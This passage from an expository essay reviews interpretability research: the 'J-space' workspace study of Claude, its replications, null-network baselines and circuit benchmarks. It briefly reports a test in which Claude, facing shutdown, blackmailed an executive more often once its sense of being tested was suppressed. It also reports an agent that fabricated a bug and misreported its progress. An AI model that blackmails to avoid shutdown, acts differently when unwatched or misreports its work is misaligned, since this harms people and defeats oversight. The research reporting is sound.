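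The comparison in the table is less informative than it looks, for the same reason. The researchers took a vector for each concept from the model's activations when it was asked to talk about that concept, and split the vector into its J-space component and the rest. At equal strength, the J-space component worked in 59% of trials and the rest in 5%, although the J-space component had only 6 to 7% of the variance. But this split puts whatever most directly promotes the word into the J-space component. The 5% fell to zero when the researchers held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their normal values in every layer. In the last layers, those coordinates are nearly the same as the scores for the words, so holding them fixed there would stop the model from saying the word however the concept had reached those layers.

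A variant of the test goes further beyond the definition. It adapts the earlier experiment with injected thoughts by planting a J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", while the model reads the message. In most trials the model named the planted concept when it described the thought, but didn't say the word earlier in its reply. A direction that only pushed the model to say "lightning" would not explain this timing.

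The definition doesn't determine when a vector becomes active, so the tests of control could easily have failed. In one test, the model had to copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. In the middle of "crookedly", the top word in the lens was "orange". When the side task was to work out 3² − 2, "nine" appeared in the lens, then "seven" in later layers. Neither word was in the prompt or the output.

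These results are better evidence of hidden content than of control. Mentioning a concept or a sum made it appear in the lens almost as often as telling the model to think about it did, and telling the model not to think about it made little difference. But when the model was told that the concept or sum was irrelevant, it appeared far less often than when it was only mentioned.

Gurnee and colleagues also argue that instructions change the J-space but not the rest of the representation. When they asked the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, "python" rose in the lens, but the reading of a probe for Python code barely changed once they removed the probe's J-space component. But they built the probe from real code, so it may detect what Python looks like on the page, which no instruction can change, and miss any representation of imagined Python that lies outside the J-space.

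### Reasoning with unspoken steps

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered "8", and "spider" appeared in the lens in the middle layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer to "6", which is neither of the swapped words. A vector that only disposed the model to say "spider" would not have changed the number, so the lens's definition does not guarantee that such a swap will work. It does make success more likely, because the lens selects directions that affect later computation.

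On 50 questions of this kind, the swap made the predicted answer the most likely one in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The swap might work only because the vector for "spider" contains a little of the vector for "8", so that swapping in "ant" also brings in some "6". In that case, swapping the intermediate step should work in the same layers as swapping the answers directly, but it took effect about 17% earlier.

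They also made vectors for the intermediate steps without the lens, from prompts that implied the same step in different ways. The J-space component accounted for only 10 to 15% of the variance in these vectors but worked as well as the J-lens vectors themselves. The rest of each vector worked in 28% of trials, and in 6% when they held the J-space coordinates of the intermediate step fixed. Those are not the coordinates of the answer, unlike in the test of report, so the definition doesn't explain why the effect nearly disappeared. This is some of their best evidence that the J-space matters for reasoning.

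One rhyme experiment contains both kinds of evidence. After "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" at the start of the next line, which the model completed as "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light". The lens averages over effects on all later tokens, so changing a word several tokens ahead is close to what it was built to do. But "coming" also changed to "morning", although the researchers hadn't swapped that word and the lens's definition gives no reason for it to change.

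The tests of flexible use applied one swap to several questions. When "France" was swapped for "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Averaging over many contexts favours vectors with consistent effects, so some success was likely, and the failures are more informative. Swaps rarely worked for animals and never for numbers, although doubling their strength raised the number of successes from 76 to 101 out of 192.

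Failures occurred mainly where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. For numbers, Gurnee and colleagues suggest that either the model calculates with them outside the workspace, or the J-lens vectors miss its real representations of them. The second explanation could account for almost any failure, so it needs separate evidence. They have such evidence for names that take several tokens. Swapping the J-lens vectors for the first fragments of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" did not change the model's answer about a composer's nationality, but swapping vectors they had built for the whole names changed it from "Russian" to "German".

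### Tasks that do not need the J-space

Global workspace theory predicts that routine processing can bypass the workspace. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the J-lens vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then identified the passage's language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in every task, so the tasks differed in whether the model used that representation.

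They made this swap only at the tokens of the question. The passage was still in Spanish, so the model could have continued it by imitation. Imitation is at most part of the explanation, because the model had the same passage available when it answered "French".

A second experiment made the swap at every token. To continue a text with lines of a certain width, a model has to count the characters in each line. Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties did not affect where the model broke the line, but when asked for the count, it gave 65 instead of 46.

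In another experiment, the model was given a sentence about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and had to name a country that the sentence was *not* describing. By the definition of the J-lens, removing the vector for "France" should make the model less likely to say "France". It did in the later workspace layers, but in the earlier ones it made the model wrongly say "France" about five times as often, apparently because the model needed that vector to avoid the word. Changing another concept's vector by the same amount had a much smaller effect. A bias towards finding sayable words would not produce this result.

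The weak point is the word "automatic", which Gurnee and colleagues use for tasks that do not need the J-space. They acknowledge that these are not always the tasks people would expect to be automatic, and suggest that independence from the J-space could serve as "an operational definition of automaticity". Under that definition, the claim that automatic tasks do not need the J-space cannot be false.

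This matters for their broadest test, in which they removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. Performance held up on multiple-choice exam questions and sentiment judgments, but on two-step questions, translation and open trivia questions it fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. These tasks also differ in whether the model chooses an answer or produces one, which could explain the results instead. But maths problems suffered much less when the model wrote out its steps, even though it then had to produce more text, which counts against this alternative.

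### Layers, capacity and broadcast

Several statistics of the lens change at about layers 38 and 92, and Gurnee and colleagues place the workspace between them. Some late boundary is inevitable, because J-lens vectors in the final layer are the model's output directions. Gurnee and colleagues call their choice of where to draw this late boundary "somewhat post-hoc". The early boundary may come from the lens, since a single average matrix might describe the first layers badly.

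Dehaene and Naccache proposed looking for ignition by presenting stimuli near the threshold of awareness. Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar test without relying on the lens. They blended the input vectors for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers the activation changed gradually with the proportions of the blend, but from about layer 38 it jumped from one country to the other.

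This resembles ignition, but the transition sharpened over a range of layers, from about 21 to 42, and eventually became sharp outside the J-space too. A network can turn graded inputs into nearly all-or-nothing outputs without having a workspace, as image classifiers do when they choose between two labels. The experiment is therefore better evidence that something changes around layer 38 than that the change is entry into a workspace.

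The estimate of 25 active vectors is well above the three or four items that human working memory is usually thought to hold, but many of the 25 express the same idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were in the top 25 of at least one workspace layer, and only one or two were in the top 25 of a single layer. When it read a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them were in the top 25 of at least one layer after the first few, including animals it had not read yet. The lens was evidently picking up the category rather than a memory of each item.

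Some of this limit comes from the measurement, because related words take up some of the top 25 places. After the single word "shark", the lens already showed "whale", "fish" and "submarine". Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study consciousness and moral status in AI, point out in their commentary that the measure also misses concepts that have no single-token name.

Interference between tasks, which Dehaene and Naccache also suggested testing, would be a better sign of limited capacity. Two concepts that the model had to hold at once appeared at the same token about as often as expected by chance. A concept and the answer to a sum did so in only 9% of cases, compared with 29% expected by chance, and the answer appeared in the lens in 72% of trials instead of 95%. So there is some competition, but two simple concepts seem to barely interfere with each other.

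To measure broadcast, Gurnee and colleagues compared how strongly MLP layers amplify different directions. Butlin and colleagues object that the lens can be expected to find influential vectors whether or not the network has a workspace. Suppose, for example, that the rest of a network multiplies one of 100 coordinates by 10 and leaves the others unchanged, and a token's score is the sum of the results. The J-lens vector is then (10, 1, 1, …, 1), because a step along the first coordinate raises the score ten times as fast. The network stretches this vector about five times as much as a typical random direction, even though the network contains nothing like a workspace.

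The lens also counts effects on later tokens. Only attention can carry information to those tokens, so the lens favours directions that attention heads copy. Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1% of heads that best relay J-lens vectors, and switching them off cut reports of planted thoughts from 54% to 9%. Some drop was likely, because the thoughts had been planted with J-lens vectors. They also looked for heads that relay a rotated copy of the J-lens vectors, with all the angles between them preserved, and found no comparable heads. The heads therefore treat the original directions differently, but part of that difference could also arise because the lens favours directions that heads copy.

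### Removing words and removing thoughts

When researchers remove J-lens vectors and the model's behaviour changes, they may have removed a thought or only the words for it. In one scenario, Claude read company emails and learned that an executive who was about to shut it down was having an affair. As Claude read the emails, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". After Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-lens vectors for about 30 such words, Claude wrote that the situation was a test in 3% of transcripts, down from 71%. Attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

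The fall is close to guaranteed, because the removed directions are the ones that make Claude say those words. The rise in blackmail doesn't follow automatically, but Neel Nanda, who wrote the third commentary, notes a confound. Claude writes out its reasoning before it acts, and writing that the situation is a test can affect what it does next. Removing the words could therefore change the behaviour even if Claude still represented its suspicion of a test in some other form.

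A similar problem affects Claude's descriptions of its own stream of consciousness. Removing the strongest J-lens directions made these descriptions detached and mechanical, while other disturbances of the same size had little effect. Before the removal, the top words in the lens often included "thinking" and "feeling". Removing a disposition to use such words should reduce their use whether or not any experience lies behind them. Descriptions of other people's experiences changed in the same way.

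A prediction about training provides better evidence. If Claude reasons with representations of things it might say, then teaching it what to say when interrupted should also change how it behaves when it isn't interrupted. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to answer questions such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" with reflections on ethical principles. They then placed it in the role of an agent that had fabricated a software bug, and asked it for a progress report without inviting it to reflect. Its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 before training to 0.07 after.

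Removing the J-lens vectors for 176 words about ethics and reflection brought the score back up to 0.22, but did not change the untrained model's score. On a second benchmark, the removal reversed only part of the improvement and made the untrained model more deceptive. Nanda liked the experiment but thought various other theories about language models could have motivated it, so its success does not favour this one.

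### Can the prediction and the evidence disagree?

Gurnee and colleagues stress that they searched only for representations the model could verbalise, and found, "rather surprisingly", that these also had the other properties. The consciousness researcher Erik Hoel does not find this surprising. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, he asks how information could be reportable without also being involved in internal reasoning or generalisation.

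Hoel's objection builds on earlier work with Johannes Kleiner. Testing a theory of consciousness requires comparing its predictions about which states are conscious with separate evidence, usually people's reports. Hoel calls it *strict dependency* when the predictions and the evidence come from the same source and so can never disagree. If a theory identifies consciousness with whatever is available for report, no report can count against it.

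This objection goes too far when applied to the reasoning experiments, because the property used to find the vectors did not settle how the model would use them. A model could compute the number of legs from one set of directions and separately convert "spider" into a form it can output. The lens would find only the output form, so a swap would change which animal the model names but not the number of legs it reports. The experiments found a result of this sort with number words, where swaps at normal strength never produced the predicted answers.

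The objection is much stronger against using the J-space to detect consciousness, because the study's only indication of which of Claude's states are conscious is what Claude says or is disposed to say. Hoel adds that the logit lens, an even more direct measure of what the model would say, captures much of the same structure. Gurnee and colleagues agree that it does, but find the logit lens less reliable in earlier layers.

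There is also the question of what "workspace" adds. Butlin and colleagues distinguish three claims of increasing strength:

- *Privileged set*: some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning.
- *Privileged stream*: these representations also form a unified whole, for instance because they compete for entry or depend on shared mechanisms.
- *Global workspace*: the stream also connects specialised modules and broadcasts the same information to all of them.

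They consider the evidence for a privileged set strong but the evidence for a stream inconclusive. For example, the special attention heads might each relay only fragments of the J-space, and the reported averages would not show this. Gurnee and colleagues themselves say they have no evidence of clearly separate modules, and nobody yet knows how information gets into the J-space.

A privileged set would be enough to explain almost all the swaps. Butlin and colleagues still don't object to the term "global workspace". They regard the study as the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that this kind of research has produced, though they remain very uncertain whether the models have experiences. But the term can make readers assume modules and competition that the experiments have not established. McDermott saw the same danger in programs with parts named "UNDERSTAND".

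Tests from outside the project help here, because nobody chose the J-space for its ability to pass them. Dehaene and Naccache suggested adapting a conditioning experiment in which people need awareness to connect two stimuli across a delay. In Claude's version, the first word of a sequence determines the last, and the number of distractors between them varies. In preliminary results, removing the J-space impaired Claude's prediction of the last word across longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent. Dehaene and Naccache also proposed a test with sequences that contain both a local and a global pattern, since people can detect the local pattern even in sleep or coma but need consciousness to detect the global one.

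### What held in other models

Nanda, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, rebuilt the lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using 25 passages of text.

| Experiment | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Report | Weak but positive effect of swaps |
| Control by instruction | Moderate success |
| Blocks of layers | Similar but less clean, with two or three overlapping bands inside the workspace |
| Prompts in several languages, prompts with typos | Replicated |
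| Word associations | Low scores, but relevant words ranked much higher than others |
| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the intermediate step had a weak effect, and swapping the answer always worked better |
| Rhymes and arithmetic | Did not replicate |

Nanda considers the core claims replicated and is convinced that models have a "cognitive space" that holds intermediate results, but declines to judge whether it resembles a global workspace. The replication is stronger evidence that the lens finds relevant words than that models reason with them. Nanda suggests that the two-step questions were too easy. A model might find the capital of the country that makes champagne by adding a general "Frenchness" to a direction for capital cities, without first identifying France. This explanation may well be right, but if it is, these questions provide no evidence of an intermediate step in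 Qwen.

The failures with rhymes and arithmetic could come from experimental error or a weaker model. The rhyme failure could also mean that Qwen models do not plan rhymes this way, since Ma and Rui found that patching the line break had almost no effect on the rhyme in Qwen3-32B. For now, the most persuasive evidence of silent reasoning in the J-space comes from Claude models, whose weights outsiders cannot examine.

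Hoel cites another analysis, by someone at the company Prime Intellect, who ran Anthropic's code on a range of open models and did not find a sharp division into three blocks of layers. Hoel calls this early work and not an exact replication, but notes that many of these models can also reason in several steps. Gurnee and colleagues had already reported that the transitions were more gradual in some models, and that analysing only some of the layers made them look sharper than they were. Gradual transitions would not undermine the swaps, which do not require sharp boundaries, but they would make the blocks poor evidence that language models in general have a workspace.

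Nanda's group also found that when Qwen read puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous sentences, the lens showed single Chinese tokens that mean "what does it mean". Steering against these tokens made Qwen less likely to recognise a pun. The evidence is preliminary, because simply removing the tokens' directions had little effect and the group had picked prompts on which the tokens were prominent. Nanda suspects that models with mostly English vocabularies have similar representations, but the J-lens would not list the phrase in those models because they have no single token for it.

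## Tests on networks where the answer is known

Researchers can't check their account of how a large language model chooses a rhyme against a known answer, so they also test their methods on networks they already understand. If a method reports a mechanism that the network lacks, the result is a false positive. When researchers have built a mechanism into the network themselves, they can check whether the method finds it.

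### A dead salmon and a random network

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. An analysis standard at the time found small volumes of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict emotional situations. The researchers had tested many volumes without correcting for the number of tests. Out of 10,000 volumes of noise, about 500 will pass a test that noise passes 5% of the time.

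In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) gave all of BERT's weights random values, so the network had learned nothing. They ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. Some patterns in the activations still correlated significantly with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

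Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations, but it would not account for the probe's success, because sentiment really is decodable from a random network. Random weights still give "terrible" and "wonderful" different vectors, so a sentence's average vector depends on its words. The probe can learn which words go with bad reviews, as a classifier that counts words would.

Méloux and colleagues therefore compare a trained network with randomised copies instead of with guessing. They apply the same method to B copies and count how many of them, k, score at least as high as the trained network. The p-value is

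p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

If three of 100 random copies match or beat the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none do, p is about 0.01, the lowest possible value with 100 copies. With only 20 copies, p is still below 0.05 if none match or beat the trained network.

They tried this on three kinds of information that researchers had already found with probes. For sentiment, now with 1,000 sentences, every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random copies, though the gap grew in the later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies.

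The third test examined a linear probe that predicts a place's latitude and longitude from a small Pythia model's activations, which looks like evidence of an internal map. The researchers kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and about 38% was still decodable after the last random layer. Training the layers did improve on this, clearly so by the end of the network, but the word vectors already contained much of the location information.

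### Why random weights are a weak comparison

An ideal null network would lack the mechanism and otherwise resemble the trained network. A random network lacks the mechanism, but it also lacks everything else that training produces. Sutter and colleagues proved that a random network still preserves the input.

If the trained network does no better than the random one, the information may still be present in both. Méloux and colleagues warn that the layers that failed the part-of-speech test may still contain information about parts of speech, because much of it is in the word vectors and survives passing through random layers. If the trained network does better, training has changed something, but perhaps not the mechanism the researcher has in mind.

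The two-bit network shows how comparison with a random network can catch one mistake but miss another. If we replace its hidden units with random weighted sums of a and b, an MLP probe can still compute XOR from them, so the comparison correctly reveals that the probe was computing XOR itself. But if the trained network had a third hidden unit that computed XOR and had no connection to the output, a linear probe would get all four cases right, compared with at most three in the random network. The result would pass the test, and someone might wrongly conclude that the network uses XOR to produce its output.

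Other null networks keep more of the trained network and answer narrower questions.

| Null network | What stays the same | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and inputs | Does the finding depend on training at all? |
| Random layers, trained word vectors | The word vectors | Do the layers add anything to the word vectors? |
| One block of layers reset | The rest of the trained network | Does the finding depend on that block? |
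| Activations rotated at random | Distances and angles between activations | Does the finding depend on individual neurons? |
| Early training checkpoint | Architecture and the training so far | Did the finding appear when the model learned the task? |

The test has to fit the method. A linear probe does just as well on rotated activations, so rotating them cannot reveal a flaw in the probe. Rotation would, however, be a good test of a claim that a particular neuron represents a concept.

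Méloux and colleagues distinguish four ways in which an interpretability result can go wrong:

- *Estimation error*: the result depends on the sample or the random seed, or the researchers ran many tests without correcting for it.
- *Misspecification*: even the best explanation of the allowed kind fits the network badly.
- *Non-identifiability*: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
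- *Mismatch*: the researchers measure one thing and make a claim about another, for instance when they find that a concept is decodable and conclude that the network computes it.

Comparing the trained network with null networks reveals much of the mismatch, though it would miss the unconnected XOR unit. Ordinary statistics deals with estimation error, which was the problem with the salmon, and misspecification shows up as a poor fit. Null networks do not help with non-identifiability, because two incompatible explanations can both fit the trained network better than any random copy.

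### Testing a proposed circuit

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components that some researchers think carries out a particular task. The components are usually attention heads and MLP layers, together with the connections between them. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) derived three tests from the properties an ideal circuit would have. To run a circuit by itself, they usually replace the activations that flow through all other connections with activations from a prompt whose key words they have changed.

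- *Equivalence*: on a random input, the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other.
- *Independence*: once the circuit is gone, how well the rest of the model does on an input is unrelated to how well the full model does on it.
- *Minimality*: no connection in the circuit is superfluous. To find out how little a superfluous connection matters, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and remove connections from those.

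The tests covered six published circuits. Two belonged to networks whose weights came directly from a program, so the true circuit was known. People had found the other four by hand in trained models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled from programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
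| Docstring (predicting variable names in code comments) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (choosing a later year for the end of a war) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled circuits show that the tests accept a true circuit, at least in a very clean network. The failures show that the circuits found by hand are not exactly right. About half of the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about 20% of those in the indirect object identification circuit, could be removed without making the circuit less faithful to the model.

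Passing the equivalence and independence tests is less informative, because a circuit passes them unless the data show otherwise. The equivalence test allows the full model a 40 to 60% chance of beating the circuit. With only five inputs, a circuit would pass even if the full model beat it on all five, because a model with a 60% chance of winning on each input would do that about 8% of the time, which is too often for the test to reject the circuit. Shi and colleagues used more data than this, but they acknowledge that they did not study how often a bad circuit would pass.

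They also compared the circuits with random circuits from the same model. This is the counterpart of testing on a null network, since it keeps the network and randomises the description. The circuits for indirect object identification and greater-than matched the model's behaviour better than most random circuits 90% as large as the whole model. So both are far from arbitrary, even though they failed all three strict tests.

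In the removal experiments on the same two circuits, replacing the whole model's activations with those from an altered prompt did less damage than replacing only the circuit's. This did not happen when the researchers set the activations to zero instead. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge the circuit by, although such damage is often used to argue that a circuit is important.

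### Planting a circuit

Researchers can also build a network around a known circuit. Tracr, a tool from 2023, does this by compiling programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. Unlike trained models, the resulting networks have mostly zero weights and activations and no superposition, so a method could do well on them simply because they contain little besides the circuit.

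Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, used Tracr networks as templates for more realistic ones. They assigned each component of the template to a component of a new, larger transformer and trained the new network to do three things:

1. Give the right answers.
2. Respond to interchange interventions as the template does. If swapping a head's activations changes the template's answer in a certain way, swapping those of the corresponding head must change the new network's answer in the same way.
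3. Give the same answer when anything outside the planted circuit is swapped.

This reverses distributed alignment search by keeping the map fixed and training the network. The third requirement was necessary because, without it, the networks passed every test of the planted components even though other components also affected the output.

Gupta and colleagues made 86 such networks and tested five methods for finding circuits on 16 of them. They used AUROC to score how well each method distinguished connections in the circuit from those outside it. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal noticeably changes the output, did significantly better than Subnetwork Probing, which learns a mask over the components. A randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen Subnetwork Probing score about 74% of the time. Earlier researchers had compared the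 two methods on circuits found mostly by hand and seen no clear difference, perhaps because some of the circuits they treated as correct were wrong. Edge Attribution Patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of each connection, did poorly, but a refined version did about as well as ACDC.

Newer methods score very high on planted circuits. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) added eight networks to the benchmark and trained a graph neural network on labeled examples to recognise circuits. Its median AUROC on 16 held-out cases was 0.946. Another method, which they fitted to each case separately without showing it the correct circuit, reached 0.950.

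### Does success carry over to natural models?

InterpBench networks resemble naturally trained ones more than Tracr networks do. Their weights have a distribution similar to that of natural networks, and when Gupta and colleagues removed the components that ACDC rejected, accuracy fell in a pattern closer to that of natural networks. But each network is very small and performs only one task. The researchers therefore describe the benchmark as a worst-case check, meaning that a method that cannot find the circuit in these networks will not give faithful results in a large model.

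A method can fail these tests for reasons peculiar to planted circuits, so its failure may not mean that it would fail on a natural model. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until every intervention gave the right result. Small gradients would put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage that they might not have in a natural model.

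A method's success on planted circuits may also not carry over to other circuits. The training procedure makes everything outside the planted circuit inert, and a method that learns from labeled examples may learn to recognise inert components. When Tan and colleagues stopped their circuit-finding network from passing information between connections, its median AUROC fell only from 0.946 to 0.926, so it could identify most of the circuit by looking at each connection separately. They limit their conclusions to planted circuits and say there is no established way to obtain provably correct circuits for real-world transformers.

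The planted answer is also less certain than it sounds. Only components in the circuit mattered under interchange interventions, or when Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with their average. When they set activations to zero, other components mattered too. They note that researchers widely regard zeroing as unreliable, but accept that the planted circuits may not be entirely true. The benchmark guarantees only that the network behaves like the circuit under the kind of intervention used in training. ACDC also relies on interventions, which may have helped it.

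Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark mostly from natural models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Since nobody knows the true circuits, they measure how much of the model's behaviour a circuit preserves:

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing)).

Here m is how strongly the output favours the correct answer over the answer to an altered prompt, and "nothing" is the model with every component replaced. If m is 4 for the model, 1 for nothing and 3.4 for the circuit, f is (3.4 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 0.8. They average f over circuits of many sizes, so that a method can't raise its score by choosing a convenient size. A companion measure counts any departure from f = 1 as an error, for researchers who also want to find the components that work against the correct answer.

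Attribution methods and methods that learn masks did best at finding circuits in this benchmark. On InterpBench, the plain versions of one method of each kind, Edge Attribution Patching and Subnetwork Probing, had done worse than ACDC. These results do not directly contradict each other, because the benchmarks use different measures and different variants of the methods, but they are a reason not to assume that a ranking on planted circuits will hold for natural models.

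A second part of the benchmark compares ways of finding an algorithm's variables in activations. Distributed alignment search did best, and SAE features did no better than individual neurons. This comparison favours alignment search, because the benchmark scores a variable by whether interventions on it have the predicted effect, which is what alignment search trains for. The test inputs are new, and for indirect object identification they include new names, so memorisation does not explain its result. But a map could also score well by working through a pathway the model does not normally use.

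The same problem affects later progress. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports a competition on this benchmark in which non-linear methods substantially improved on earlier scores for finding variables. The models may store those variables non-linearly, but part of the improvement may come from the maps themselves, since non-linear maps also reached perfect IIA on language models with random weights. Running the winning methods on randomised copies of the same models would show how much of the improvement comes from the maps.

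### One message, three possible answers

Random networks differ from trained ones in too many ways, and planted circuits may be too artificial. He and Wu's (2026) study of global workspaces, *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, combines the two approaches in a more informative way. It examines what a network does with the messages that pass between its parts. According to global workspace theory, specialised processes *use* what the workspace broadcasts to them, but a network can depend on a broadcast channel without using it in this way.

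Their main model has 6.9 million parameters and answers questions about small worlds of four people, four objects and four places. One module reads only records of who holds what, such as "The holder of football is Jeff." Another reads only records of where people are. Answering "Where is the football?" requires information to pass from the first module, the *source*, to the second, the *receiver*, which produces the answer. The information can pass only through a shared workspace that broadcasts messages to all the modules. The researchers trained the model only on final answers and did not specify what the messages should contain.

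The receiver might get the name "Jeff" and look up where Jeff is, which He and Wu call *recombination*. This is what the theory describes. Or the message might already contain the answer, "room", and the receiver just passes it on, which they call *relay*. In both cases the network answers correctly and fails if someone cuts the channel.

To tell them apart, the researchers transplant a message between two worlds:

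1. In the recipient world, Jeff holds the football and is in the room. Bill is in the hospital.
2. In the donor world, Bill holds the football and is in the kitchen.
3. Run the model on the donor world and save the source's message.
4. Run it on the recipient world, put in the saved message in place of the source's own, and let everything else proceed normally.

| What the receiver does with the message | Answer |
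|---|---|
| Ignores it | room |
| Relays the answer it contains | kitchen |
| Looks up the person it names in its own records | hospital |

An ordinary patching experiment would usually change only who holds the football. Bill would then be in the hospital in both worlds, so relay and recombination would both give "hospital". Moving Bill to the kitchen in the donor world makes them give different answers.

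### Checking the test before using it

He and Wu first built reference networks whose design determines where the computation happens. In two of them, the receiver's output depended only on the source's message, so the source had to work out the answer. In the other two, the receiver had to look up a person in its own records. All four networks solved the task and depended on the channel. The transplant produced the relay answer in all 2,048 cases for the first pair and the recombination answer in all 2,048 for the second.

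The result for the main models means little without tests on networks where the answer is known. The researchers trained four main models, which answered 98% of new two-step questions correctly. After a transplant, these models gave the recombination answer in 97.2% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% without one. They gave the donor's answer in 1.0% of cases and their original answer in 0.7%.

Further interventions indicate that the message determines whose record the receiver looks up. The receiver finds a record by computing a query, a vector that it matches against the records. When the researchers left the transplanted message in place but restored the receiver's original queries in the final round, the original output returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. When they instead kept the original message and inserted only the altered queries, the output matched that of the full transplant, again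 in 2,047 cases. Random changes of the same size to the queries left at least 93% of the effect in place.

The most useful comparison is between two models that differ only in their training data. In both, the source could read all the records and work out the answer alone. For the first model, the researchers scrambled the receiver's location records during training, so it could succeed only by relying on the source. For the second, they left the records intact. When tested with intact records, each model answered at least 511 of 512 questions correctly and failed without the workspace. An ordinary patch made both give the donor's answer every time. The three-answer transplant produced the relay answer in 511 of 512 cases for the first model and the recombination answer in all 512 for the second.

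Each model is a much better null network for the other than a random network would be, because the two have the same architecture, the same starting point and nearly the same accuracy, but only one has the mechanism in question. The researchers also confirmed the verdicts by changing one module's records and checking which module's records the answer followed. Four more models relayed in 428 to 512 of 512 cases, even though the receiver's records were scrambled in only a quarter of their two-step training examples.

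A different design produced the third outcome. It had four modules, competition for the workspace and a broadcast to all the modules, but a single module could read all the records. Two such models answered every question correctly, and replacing the broadcast with one from another input changed none of 2,048 outputs. Someone who inspected only the architecture would have found a global workspace without learning that the models didn't use its broadcast to answer.

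Switching off a channel can also make it seem less important than it is. He and Wu gave two models a second route between the modules and trained them to cope without the workspace. With the workspace switched off, the models lost only 22 and 6 correct answers out of 512. Yet transplanting a message changed 76 and 134 outputs to the recombination answer, compared with 3 and 2 for random noise of the same size.

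### A pretrained transformer

The researchers also tried the test on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary language model. The model first answered a question about who owned something by writing a name. A new message then gave it a table of names and locker codes and asked for the owner's code. The transplant replaced the model's early-layer activation for the name with one from a run where the owner was different.

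The recombination answer appeared in 71 of 128 cases with the transplant, compared with 12 without it. Of the 72 outputs that changed, 70 passed both follow-up tests, which here acted on the attention pattern the model uses to read the table. Random patterns of comparable size passed in 2 of 72 cases.

This is good evidence that the test can work outside a purpose-built network, but the effect is much weaker than 97%. In 56 cases the output did not change. The model also had sources of the information other than the name's activation, since it still answered 69 of 128 questions correctly, compared with 100 normally, when the researchers blanked out what later tokens could read from that activation. The researchers also knew in advance where the message would be, because they designed the task so that the model writes it down as a word.

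### What the test takes for granted

The transplant test avoids the main weakness of alignment search. The researchers copy a whole message unchanged, so no trained map can perform the computation in place of the network. The three different answers would not be enough evidence by themselves, because the XOR map for the two-bit network also produced an output that neither input gives on its own.

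The test needs a message that researchers can locate, a receiver with information of its own, and worlds in which the three answers differ. He and Wu built most of this into the main model by deciding which module reads which records and which module answers each type of question. They left the model to learn what to send and how to use it.

The division into modules matters most, because the difference between relay and recombination depends on it. In the model that ignored its broadcast, the one reading module first looks up who holds the football and then uses the result to look up where that person is. If we counted the two lookups as separate modules, with the reader's internal state as the message between them, the same network would count as recombining. Likewise, a source that works out the whole answer before sending it must combine the two facts internally. The weights do not determine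 where one module ends and the next begins, so the result partly reflects a choice the researchers made before the test.

This choice is reasonable in a purpose-built network, because the modules have separate memories and only one channel between them. A pretrained transformer has no such boundaries, and every layer can read from the same residual stream. He and Wu consider representations like the J-space a natural next target, but say that the tests apply only once someone has identified what uses those representations. Gurnee and colleagues found no evidence of clearly separate modules in Claude, so it is not yet clear what would count as the receiver.

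## How many descriptions fit, and what a finite experiment can settle

No measurement can show whether a network's two lookups belong to one module or to two. Statisticians would call this a failure of *identifiability*, the property that only one admissible description fits the available evidence.

Suppose we know only that two numbers add up to 10. We cannot identify them, because 3 and 7 fit as well as 4 and 6. Hearing the sum again would not help, but learning their difference would. We could also decide to accept only equal numbers, which leaves 5 and 5, but we would then have given that answer whatever the numbers really were.

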